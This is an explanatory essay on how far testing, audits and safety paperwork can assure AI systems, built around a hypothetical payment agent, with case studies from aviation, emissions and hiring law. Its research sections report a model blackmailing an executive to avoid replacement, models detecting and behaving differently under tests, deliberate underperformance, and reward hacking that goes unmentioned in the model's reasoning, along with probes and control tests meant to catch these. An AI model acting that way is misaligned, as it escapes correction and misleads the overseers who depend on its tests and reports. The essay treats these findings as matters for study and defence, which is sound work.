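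Attackers are a harder problem because they choose which cases the system faces. A fraudster who finds one wording that deceives the agent can send it thousands of times, so the failure rate on ordinary invoices is a poor guide to the losses. Red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, suits this threat better. It can prove that a weakness exists, but an unsuccessful attack shows only that this team failed with the time and access it had. For critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby think random testing and red-teaming both give very low confidence. They argue that moving from everyday to critical reliability requires different methods of development and justification, not just more effort with the usual ones.

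Every update to the model also weakens its test record. If the developer retrains the model after it passes 10,000 tests, those results describe a system that is no longer in use. The developer can repeat the tests or argue that the change could not have affected the tested behaviour, which is difficult when nobody can trace what the retraining altered. The same applies when the developer fixes a failure found in testing, because the repaired version has no test record of its own. Adjusting the model until it passes the same 10,000 cases does not solve the problem, because the model has then been fitted to those cases and they are no longer a random sample of its work.

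### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. Test cases often contain clues, such as invented company names or an implausibly convenient chance to break the rules.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. Models read 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and estimated how likely each was to come from a test. The estimates were scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a group of people. Both the models and the people did better on agent tasks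 than on chats. Developers have since released much more capable models, so 0.83 is probably too low for current ones.

A model's recognition that it is being tested undermines the test only if that recognition changes what the model does. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues placed models in a fictional company, where the model read emails showing that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, they asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was in a test. This suggests that recognition changed the model's behaviour, but the two groups depended on the model's own judgement, so something else that varied between runs could have influenced both that judgement and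 the decision to blackmail.

Anthropic's researchers came closer to a causal test with Claude Sonnet 4.5, also in 2025. The model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, and it may have recognised other tests without writing so. When the researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind studies the internals of models, describes this work as an influential case study in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

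A model's ability to recognise tests can greatly raise the 3/n bound. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Of 10,000 clean results, only the 1,000 from tests it did not recognise are evidence about real use. The bound rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, or 30,000 failures a day. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean results gives a bound. Testers can make recognition harder by replaying real customer cases, but they also need to test rare and dangerous situations, for which few real cases exist.

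A model might also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, so a low score on a test for dangerous abilities is reassuring only if the model was trying. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Can good behaviour rule out a hidden objective?

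The argument by Seth and Sankarapu that clean tests cannot rule out a hidden objective has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model lacks certain latent properties, such as a hidden objective.
2. Behavioural evaluation records only what the model outputs under test conditions.
3. A model with a hidden objective can produce the same outputs under those conditions as a model without one.
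4. If two hypotheses predict the same evidence, that evidence gives no reason to prefer either.
5. Clean behavioural tests therefore cannot establish that the hidden objective is absent.

The fourth step follows from probability theory. To update the odds that a system has a hidden objective after a clean test record, a tester multiplies the prior odds by the probability of a clean record if the objective exists, divided by the probability of a clean record if it does not. If the two probabilities are equal, the clean record does not change the odds.

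The argument depends mostly on the third step, and on how well models can conceal their objectives. Suppose a tester initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent secretly favours a certain account. If the tests would expose half of all agents with such an objective, a clean record lowers that probability to about 5%. If they would expose none, it stays at 10%. Clean results are therefore evidence against clumsy concealment, but they are weakest against the models that conceal best, and the tester cannot tell from the tests which kind of model they have.

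The table applies Seth and Sankarapu's categories of claim to the payment agent.

| Claim | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on bias or on errors under specified conditions | Yes | No | The agent misreads fewer than 1% of blurred invoices |
| A capability is present | Yes | No | The agent can read invoices in Spanish |
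| No hidden objective | No | Yes | The agent has no secret preference for one supplier |
| No deception | No | Yes | The agent never tries to mislead the manager |

Developers often need to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but the table leaves this claim out. Success at a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails may lack the ability, need better instructions or tools, or be hiding what it can do. Elsewhere in the paper, Seth and Sankarapu treat narrow limits on capability as testable and limits on catastrophic capability as beyond what behavioural tests can support, but they do not explain exactly where the boundary lies.

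The two faults that Seth and Sankarapu call "fragile assurance" need different remedies. If a payment company reports its AI agent's error rate but keeps the test invoices secret, outsiders cannot reproduce the result, and publishing the invoices solves the problem. If the company publishes all the invoices but cites the test as proof that the agent has no secret preferences, the claim goes beyond the evidence, and repeating the test will not fix that.

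### The audit gap in 21 laws and policies

Seth and Sankarapu rank access to an AI system on a five-step scale, from using a model as any customer would to inspection by the state. For each law or policy, they compare the level of access that its accepted evidence assumes (A) with the highest level that outside evaluators routinely get (V). When V is lower than A, they call the difference the audit gap.

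The analysis covered 21 instruments. Seventeen are laws, standards or guidelines from 13 jurisdictions. The other four, included for comparison, are a 2019 OECD recommendation, a UN resolution, companies' voluntary frameworks and a vetoed Californian bill. A green rating means that outsiders can already check an instrument's claims, amber that they could do so with controlled access, and red that they would need access they do not have at scale. Sixteen instruments were rated amber and three red, including California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a questionnaire, was rated partly green because many of its claims concern measurable things such as robustness and bias. The UN resolution received no rating.

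These results deserve less weight than the logical argument. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly normative, since V depends on a judgement about what outsiders should ordinarily be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text and took the rest from secondary sources and official summaries. They also refer to four red rows when their table has three, and they say SB 53, one of the four they checked, has no civil penalties, although the act allows up to $1 million per violation.

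The coding of SB 53 also depends heavily on interpretation. The law accepts the developer's own tests and documents as evidence, which would not require deep access to the model. Seth and Sankarapu coded it red because they read its reporting duties as implicitly assuming that developers can show the absence of hidden objectives. Anyone who reads an instrument that way will find an audit gap, because outsiders cannot yet verify such a claim. Changing the colours of five disputed rows did not alter their overall finding, but this offers limited reassurance because the finding follows so closely from how they read the instruments. They also concede that legislators may have chosen to require a documented process because nobody could verify the outcome.

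Both authors work at Lexsi Labs, a company that interprets and aligns AI models, and they recommend that regulators make more use of the kind of evidence their own field produces. This is a reason to check the coding independently, but it doesn't affect whether the argument about hidden objectives is valid.

### Usable bounds without knowing what the model wants

Defenders of behavioural evaluation reply that regulators can act on probabilities without needing certainty. A good evaluation can bound failures, and a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, can state the assumptions behind that bound. Aviation and medical regulators already work this way. Seth and Sankarapu accept this for claims that break down into measurable parts, but answer that engineers understand how aircraft and medical devices fail much better than how AI models fail, and that physics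 or chemistry limits the conditions in which those products operate.

For safety cases, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend separating the measured claim, such as "we ran 10,000 tests and found no failures", from the useful claim that someone wants to draw from it, such as "the agent is safe to use". Moving from the first to the second requires a stated theory, and a sceptical reviewer asks whether the same evidence would also support the opposite conclusion. If the concern is that the agent misreads invoices, the theory is random sampling, which works if the sample is good. If the concern is a hidden objective, a clean test record is consistent with the agent being either safe or unsafe, and no accepted theory justifies concluding from that record that it is safe.

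Researchers in AI control take another approach, which does not require knowing the model's goals. They design safeguards that should limit harm even if the model is working against its users. To test the payment system this way, the company would replace the agent's normal instructions with an order to steal, let a skilled team help it, and count how much money got past the approval check. The result would not depend on the agent behaving honestly, because the testers would have told it to be dishonest, but it would depend on the team being at least as inventive as a model with a real hidden objective.

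Seth and Sankarapu regard control as complementary because it limits risk only while the safeguards hold and does not show whether the model has the property that a law addresses. Control also offers little protection against a model whose bad advice could do damage without triggering a safeguard.

### Reading the model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal a plan that is not apparent from the final answer. It can also show that a model has recognised that it is being tested. But the text is itself an output, and training can change it separately from the behaviour it describes.

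During a training run for its Gemini 4 Argon model, Google accidentally applied a penalty meant to discourage reward hacking to the model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking is when a model earns a good score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that merely satisfies the automatic checks. Google described the accident when it released the model, in a post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and in the accompanying safety report.

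Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have wrongly concluded that the model was hacking less.

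Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning it. The affected run was small and was not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger runs. Google gave the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

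Written reasoning may become less informative even without such a mistake. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that researchers have a poor understanding of how well many monitoring techniques work, and that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

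### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing text. To build a linear probe for deception, researchers record the activations h as the model produces answers labelled honest or deceptive. They then find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·h + b higher for the deceptive answers than for the honest ones. They can then apply the probe to new answers and flag those scoring above a chosen threshold.

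Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested such probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Their tests included a model that conceals insider trading and one that deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. When the threshold was set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers.

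If the deception probe checks 10 million answers a day, its 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100,000 false alarms. If one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, the probe catches roughly 970 of the 1,000 deceptive answers, and about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues themselves judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

Seth and Sankarapu draw on these results to propose a pilot scheme in which an independent body would set a minimum AUROC of 0.95. A developer and its checker could raise this minimum but not lower it. But if the scores for honest and deceptive answers follow normal curves of equal width, a probe that just meets this minimum catches only about half of the deceptive answers at a 1% false-alarm rate. A regulator would do better to set the detection rate and the false-alarm rate directly.

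If a law or contract rewards a high score on the probe, a developer could also game it by training the model until its activations pass, even if the model's behaviour in use depends on something else. This resembles Google's accident, where training pressure changed the written reasoning that people were watching but left the problem in place. Even without gaming, a probe is limited by the examples used to train it. Researchers can instruct a model to lie and label the answer, but they have few confirmed cases of a model deceiving people for its own reasons, and those might look different inside the model.

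To make gaming harder, the pilot would require other evidence alongside the probe. One kind is activation patching, in which a researcher replaces activations at one place in the model with those from a different input and observes whether the behaviour changes, to test whether that place influences the behaviour. The developer would also have to show that the relevant internal pattern appeared during safety training, by comparing the model before and after. The checker would repeat these tests inside a secure computing environment that keeps the model's weights hidden, and publish the results whether or not they held up. Seth and Sankarapu think that probes and smaller-scale patching are feasible today for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that full patching of models with 405 billion or more is not yet practical under these conditions.

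The pilot does not yet cover the claim that motivates it, that the model has no hidden objective. It accepts only claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context" that a checker can decide on a set of held-out cases, such as the claim that a model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons. Internal evidence could strengthen a claim of this form.

The most direct evidence on hidden objectives comes from a contest that Marks and colleagues ran at Anthropic in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which lacked access to the model's internals and training data, did not. The result shows that greater access can help, but not how much access to the internals contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the training data. The researchers also knew that the model had a hidden objective.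 If a search of an ordinary model found nothing, the model might have no hidden objective, or the tools might have missed it.

Researchers have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Seth and Sankarapu, writing in May 2026, counted this shift as part of a retreat from deep verification and named Anthropic as the main exception. By December, Anthropic's team had made a similar shift to work likely to help safety within 6 to 18 months. But both teams still study model internals, and their practical approach is well suited to the kind of simple probes that Seth and Sankarapu want checkers to use.

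Lindsey says Anthropic increasingly needs such tools to investigate misbehaviour and to catch what models no longer write down. Anthropic already monitors its deployed models using tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The payment company could reasonably use a probe to choose which of the agent's messages a person should read first, but it would still need the approval check in the bank software.

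## How safety compliance turns into paperwork

A written approval policy and 1,000 correctly paid invoices cannot show that the payment company's approval check works. But suppose the law requires the company to file only these two records each year. The regulator has few staff, so it confirms only that every company has filed and that the forms are complete. A clerk then notices that payments marked "urgent" skip the check. The forms have no space for this, and the manager who would have to report it has just signed a statement that the check works. The company can meet every formal requirement for years without reducing the risk.

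The accounting scholar Michael Power described this pattern in *The Audit Society* (1997), a study of the rapid growth of auditing in Britain from the 1980s. Auditors can rarely judge medical treatment or university teaching directly, so they check the organisation's quality-control systems, and the organisation learns to produce the records they need. Sometimes it sets up a separate office to satisfy the auditors and leaves the real work unchanged. Other times, staff change their work to look good in the records and neglect whatever is hard to record. Power also observed that when an audit fails to prevent a scandal, people usually demand more auditing.

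### Safety work that cannot reveal a problem

Some safety work makes people more confident even though they learn little about the danger. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, call this "probative blindness". They define it as a property of a specific activity, done by particular people at a particular time, because the same technique may be informative when other people use it. The people involved must also expect the activity to provide information, so a safety poster campaign does not count.

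The battery of the Boeing 787 is one example. Its manufacturer, GS Yuasa, drove a nail through one cell and concluded from this single documented test that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. The test used a development version of the battery and was run below the maximum operating temperature. Thales, which designed the power subsystem, relied on the conclusion in its own analysis, Boeing relied on Thales, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the result. These later reviews added confidence but no new evidence about whether a fire could spread. The final assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke below one in ten billion flight hours. At that rate, about 0.000005 failures would be expected in the first 52,000 hours, but two batteries failed in that time.

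People who already believe that a system is safe tend to blame the test for a bad result. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, its crew tested the cement that sealed the well. Pressure in the drill pipe rose, which meant the seal had failed. The crew attributed the rise to a "bladder effect", then took a reading from a different pipe and accepted that instead. Managers can also reverse the burden of proof. During the space shuttle Columbia's last flight in 2003, they required engineers to prove that a piece of foam had made the shuttle unsafe, instead of requiring them to show that it was safe to land.

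Warnings can also get lost as they move up an organisation. In February 2009, industry representatives told Australian officials planning a home insulation programme about deaths in New Zealand involving foil insulation. The officials and their consultants then held risk workshops, but the resulting register left out training and workplace safety. Officials told the minister they had a "comprehensive risk assessment". The consultants later said they had only run the process and were not experts in the risks, while the officials said they had hired the consultants as experts. Four young installers died, two by electrocution while fitting foil.

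Rae and Alexander chose four well-documented disasters and worked backwards to their causes, so they cannot tell how often the same conditions exist without causing harm. They present their explanations as cautious hypotheses.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe heated to about 400 degrees, in a bay with no system for putting out fires. The Nimrod had a safety case, which British rules had required for military aircraft since 2002. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote most of it, a Ministry of Defence team completed it, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser.

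The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the safety case listed the fatal hazard as number H73. BAE Systems had left H73 "Open" and "Unclassified". It had left 40% of all the hazards open, but at the handover meetings it gave the impression that the work was complete. The Ministry team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without having read any of the reports. Each organisation could point to a document in which another had apparently done its part, but none had established that fuel could not reach the hot pipe.

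The head of the Ministry team, identified by Army Technology as Baber, said the team had graded an explosion in the bay "improbable", and that a higher grade would have required further action. The people involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. When a hot-air duct ruptured in another Nimrod in November 2004, during work on the safety case, they did not treat it as a warning.

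*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) adds that the crews and engineers at the Nimrods' home base did not help write the safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. They were the people most likely to know about leaks. Haddon-Cave also found that auditors of military safety cases tended to examine the process and ignore the substance. Such an auditor could have confirmed that the Nimrod had a hazard log, an independent adviser and all the required signatures.

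### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Regulators can make a real measurement and still learn little from it. In the United States, they measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory as it ran on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel and the pattern of speeds, then switched the emission controls fully on, but it weakened them on the road. The US Environmental Protection Agency announced in September 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had installed the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

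Regulators mistakenly treated one predictable test as evidence about ordinary driving. Repeating the test would not have helped, because the software would have detected it every time, much as some AI models detect evaluations. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars around California with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, although both had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen offered technical excuses for more than a year, then admitted the deception after regulators refused to approve its next models without an explanation.

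### Delegated certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA's engineers cannot examine every part of a new aircraft, so the agency authorises some of Boeing's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. The people who know the aircraft best can then do much of the work, while the FAA's engineers concentrate on the greatest risks. But the FAA needs current information about those risks to decide well which parts its own engineers should check.

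On the 737 MAX, the safety information Boeing gave the FAA was out of date. MCAS, the automatic function involved in both fatal crashes, pushed the nose down by moving part of the tail. Boeing first described it as moving the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time, then raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development. *The Seattle Times* reported in March 2019 that the safety analysis sent to the FAA still gave the lower figure. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded in 2021 that the FAA's certification engineers had not fully understood the revised function. They had therefore left much of the checking to Boeing based on a description of a weaker system.

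Some people at Boeing did have worrying information before the two crashes, which killed 346 people. In its final report in 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives described a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, a result the pilot considered catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within about four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the responding employees who did checks for the FAA reported undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

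### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers from using certain software in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 50% of men and 35% of women, the impact ratio is 35/50, or 0.7. American employers usually try to keep this ratio above 0.8, a rule of thumb from federal anti-discrimination guidance. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer whose audited software scores 0.3 can comply by publishing the figure and notifying applicants.

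According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also let the auditor decide how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out data from certain periods if the employer discloses this.

About five months after the law took effect in July 2023, 155 student investigators looked for these documents from 391 employers and found audits from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). The employers without audits did not necessarily break the law, as Wright and colleagues (2024) explain in *Null Compliance*. The law covers software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. It may therefore apply to only one of two employers using the same product. Outsiders cannot see how much weight an employer gives the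 output, so they cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

An employer may have posted nothing because it uses no such software, because it believes the law does not apply, or because its lawyers advised it not to publish a completed audit. It may also have notified applicants by email, which the investigators would not have seen. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but not those that break the law.

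Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The software may be fair, or employers with worse results may not have published them. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a bad ratio, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, and publishing the ratio could lead to a more expensive discrimination case.

The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it ineffective. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* that the responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The department never checked whether complaints were reaching it. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's telephone hotline, 75% never reached the department. Applicants also have little reason to complain about software if they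 don't know the employer used it.

The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These were not confirmed violations, but the difference suggests that the department's low count resulted more from how it reviewed the audits than from the companies' compliance. The department had not asked the city's technology office to help decide whether companies had broken the law. It agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

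### Audits of large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act goes further than the New York law. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society, such as harm to children or elections. Each must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gives an opinion on each legal duty, and a single negative finding makes the overall opinion negative. Several of the first audit reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, had negative overall opinions, so the auditors did more than approve whatever the companies had written.

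Critics were more concerned about the standard that the auditors applied. The Act requires measures against risk to be reasonable, proportionate and effective, but there was no agreed benchmark for any of these terms, and auditors often used definitions supplied by the platforms. An auditor could confirm that a platform had followed its own method for assessing harm to teenagers without finding out whether teenagers were being harmed. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform* (2024) that the Act also encourages platforms to turn decisions about speech into standardised, countable steps that auditors can check. This resembles Power's account of organisations that change their work to suit the audit.

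The European Commission began investigating the social network X in December 2023. In July 2024, before the first audit reports came out, it announced its preliminary view that X was breaking the law. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. An investigator can inspect all three directly, so the fine provides little evidence about whether the audits can detect poor management of less visible risks.

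### Scores for AI companies' safety frameworks

Since a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which describe how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest possible standard. It scored lower for saying the company "may" do something than for saying it "will". One researcher scored three of the four areas of criteria, a second scored the fourth, governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

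Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. The table's last column shows the score a company would get if it combined the best existing answer to each criterion.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Best answers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
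| Reducing risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |

The companies scored lowest on looking for unfamiliar kinds of danger, with none above 10%. None reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive responsible for risk was also zero. For the danger of losing control of a model, most companies described research they hoped to do, rather than safeguards.

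The scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. But a company that copied the best existing provisions would score 54%, three times the median, so the companies could improve considerably without inventing anything new. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta scored 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a separate assessment that also considered other evidence, gave them 5% and 20%. The researchers work at SaferAI, which also helped to write the framework of G42, the company in third place. The scores cover Anthropic's framework of May 2025, not the version that replaced it in February 2026.

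A company could raise its score by writing a better document and changing nothing else. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether commitments exist, not whether they are good or whether companies keep them. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without the usual report. An earlier draft of the framework included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded these thresholds on cyberattack tests, and the final framework, published a month after the model, left them out.

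### When paperwork helps

Written records still have advantages that conversations and tests can't replace. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that courts give written evidence more weight than spoken testimony, and that records preserve the reasons for safety decisions when staff move on. Even after the Nimrod investigation, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable". He wanted them to be short, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and proposed calling them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. After the crash, the Nimrod hazard log helped him establish who was responsible, because it showed that BAE Systems had left H73 open and that the Ministry team had later rated it tolerable.

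Documents can also make deception easier to punish. When Volkswagen applied for approval of its cars, American law required it to list any software that altered their emission controls. Leaving the software out was therefore a violation in itself, regardless of the laboratory test results. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to charges that included importing cars by means of false statements and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

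This defence of paperwork holds when a document contains a claim specific enough to be false, and when somebody has the access and the motive to check it against the facts. Researchers with portable equipment did that check on Volkswagen, but nobody did it for the Nimrod before it crashed. A framework's commitment to pause development "as appropriate" fails the first condition, because hardly any decision could contradict it. If the payment company stated that no payment above $500 left its account without approval last year, an auditor could test the statement against bank records.

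Penalties for breaking written promises can lead companies to write vaguer ones. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for violating its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. A law can reduce this problem by specifying what the document must contain. For example, New York City could require every employer to state whether it uses hiring software and how much weight it gives the output. An employer that filed nothing would then be in breach, and a false answer would be signed evidence against the employer that filed it.

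## Assessing the whole system that produces the risk

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod's safety case, and each relied on work that another had not done. An assessment of only one of them could have missed the danger. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory of how such accidents happen. The hazard analysis based on her theory starts from the harm and works back through the people, software and organisations that should prevent it.

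### Safety as a problem of control

Investigators often describe an accident as a chain of events, each triggering the next. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, objects that they choose the events and the links between them partly arbitrarily, and that this choice largely determines what gets the blame. In 1995 an American Airlines jet was approaching Cali, Colombia, when a pilot typed "R" into the flight computer to select a radio beacon called Rozo. The computer used that letter for a beacon near Bogotá, so it turned the aircraft towards mountains, where it crashed. An investigator could blame the pilot for not checking the entry, the chart for labelling Rozo "R", the airline's training, or the lack of an international standard for navigation data. Each explanation fits the facts and suggests a different remedy.

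Leveson explains accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of events. A safe system needs constraints on its behaviour, each enforced by a controller, which may be a program, a person or an organisation. Accidents happen when a constraint is missing or inadequately enforced. To enforce a constraint, the controller needs a goal, a way to act, a model of the current situation, and feedback that keeps the model accurate.

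Accidents often happen because the controller's model is wrong, even though no part has broken. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. Engineers expected the sensors to produce false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this into the software's requirements. The software registered these signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

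The same kind of control operates at every level of society. Legislatures pass laws, regulators turn them into rules and certificates, company managers set policies and budgets, and staff supervise the machines. Information about accidents, audits and near misses has to travel back up, or people at the higher levels will act on an outdated model of the system. The FAA, for example, relied on an out-of-date description of MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX. Delays cause similar trouble. Leveson notes that a standard can take years to change, so people lower down may have to adapt it to new technology.

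### A hazard analysis of the payment agent

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) uses this theory to look for hazards before an accident. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps. Analysts define the losses to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, look for control actions that could be unsafe, and work out what could cause them.

The payment company wants to avoid two losses: paying someone who has no valid claim, and losing a supplier over an unpaid debt. A hazard is a state of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. One hazard is an unchecked payment, in which more than $500 leaves the account before anyone has checked that the invoice is genuine. This does no harm if the invoice is genuine, but the company cannot control what fraudsters send, so it has to prevent unchecked payments. The other hazard is a late payment, in which a valid invoice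 is still unpaid after thirty days.

Analysts turn each hazard into a constraint that rules it out. For example, a person must check every payment above $500 before the money leaves, and the company must pay valid invoices within thirty days. Analysts also add constraints for when prevention fails, such as detecting an unchecked payment and trying to recall it. The first constraint is stricter than the company's original rule, which required a person to approve the payment but not to check anything.

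The bank account is at the bottom of the control diagram. The runtime monitor releases or blocks payments, and the bank reports which have gone through. The agent sends payment requests to the monitor and receives a confirmation or a reason for refusal. Above them, a manager approves or refuses large payments after receiving the amount, the account and the original invoice. The finance director sets the $500 limit, decides how many managers handle approvals, and receives a monthly report of payments and known losses. The director answers to the board, and the company answers to regulators and the courts.

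Analysts consider four ways in which each control action in the diagram could be unsafe. The table lists them for the manager's approval, with one possible cause of each. The last row applies only to actions that continue over time, so it assumes that the company allows standing approvals for regular bills.

| Type of unsafe approval | Example | Hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The manager approves a forged invoice | Unchecked payment | The manager reads the agent's summary instead of the invoice |
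| Missing | The manager never answers a request to pay a valid invoice | Late payment | The request went to someone on leave |
| Too early or too late | The manager approves before anyone has confirmed a supplier's new bank details | Unchecked payment | The approval screen does not show that confirmation is pending |
| Too long or too short | A standing approval for rent continues after the lease ends | Unchecked payment | Nobody told the manager that the lease had ended |

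A correct instruction can also fail to take effect. If the manager notices a fraud and suspends the agent, payments already queued at the bank may still go out. Analysts record an unsafe action even when another safeguard should catch it, because that safeguard might fail.

A less obvious reason the forged invoice in the first row might be approved is that the manager has too many requests to check. Suppose a proper check takes three minutes and the manager has eight hours a day for checking, which is enough for 160 requests. If the agent sends 400, the manager must either leave 240 waiting or approve some without reading them. Suppliers complain about late payments, but nobody complains about a skipped check until a fraud succeeds, so the manager will be tempted to skip checks. Skipped checks don't show up in the log, which records only that the manager pressed the button. Leveson describes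 a similar fault in major accidents including Three Mile Island, where a signal showed operators that power had reached a valve but not whether the valve had moved.

The analysis therefore adds a constraint on workload. If a manager receives n requests a day, each check takes t minutes and the manager has T minutes available, then n × t must not exceed T. The finance director can enforce this by hiring more approvers or raising the limit, but first needs information missing from the monthly report, such as how long managers spend on each request. Testing the agent's outputs would not have revealed this constraint, because all 400 requests could be accurate and the manager would still not have time to read them.

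### Applying STPA to frontier AI

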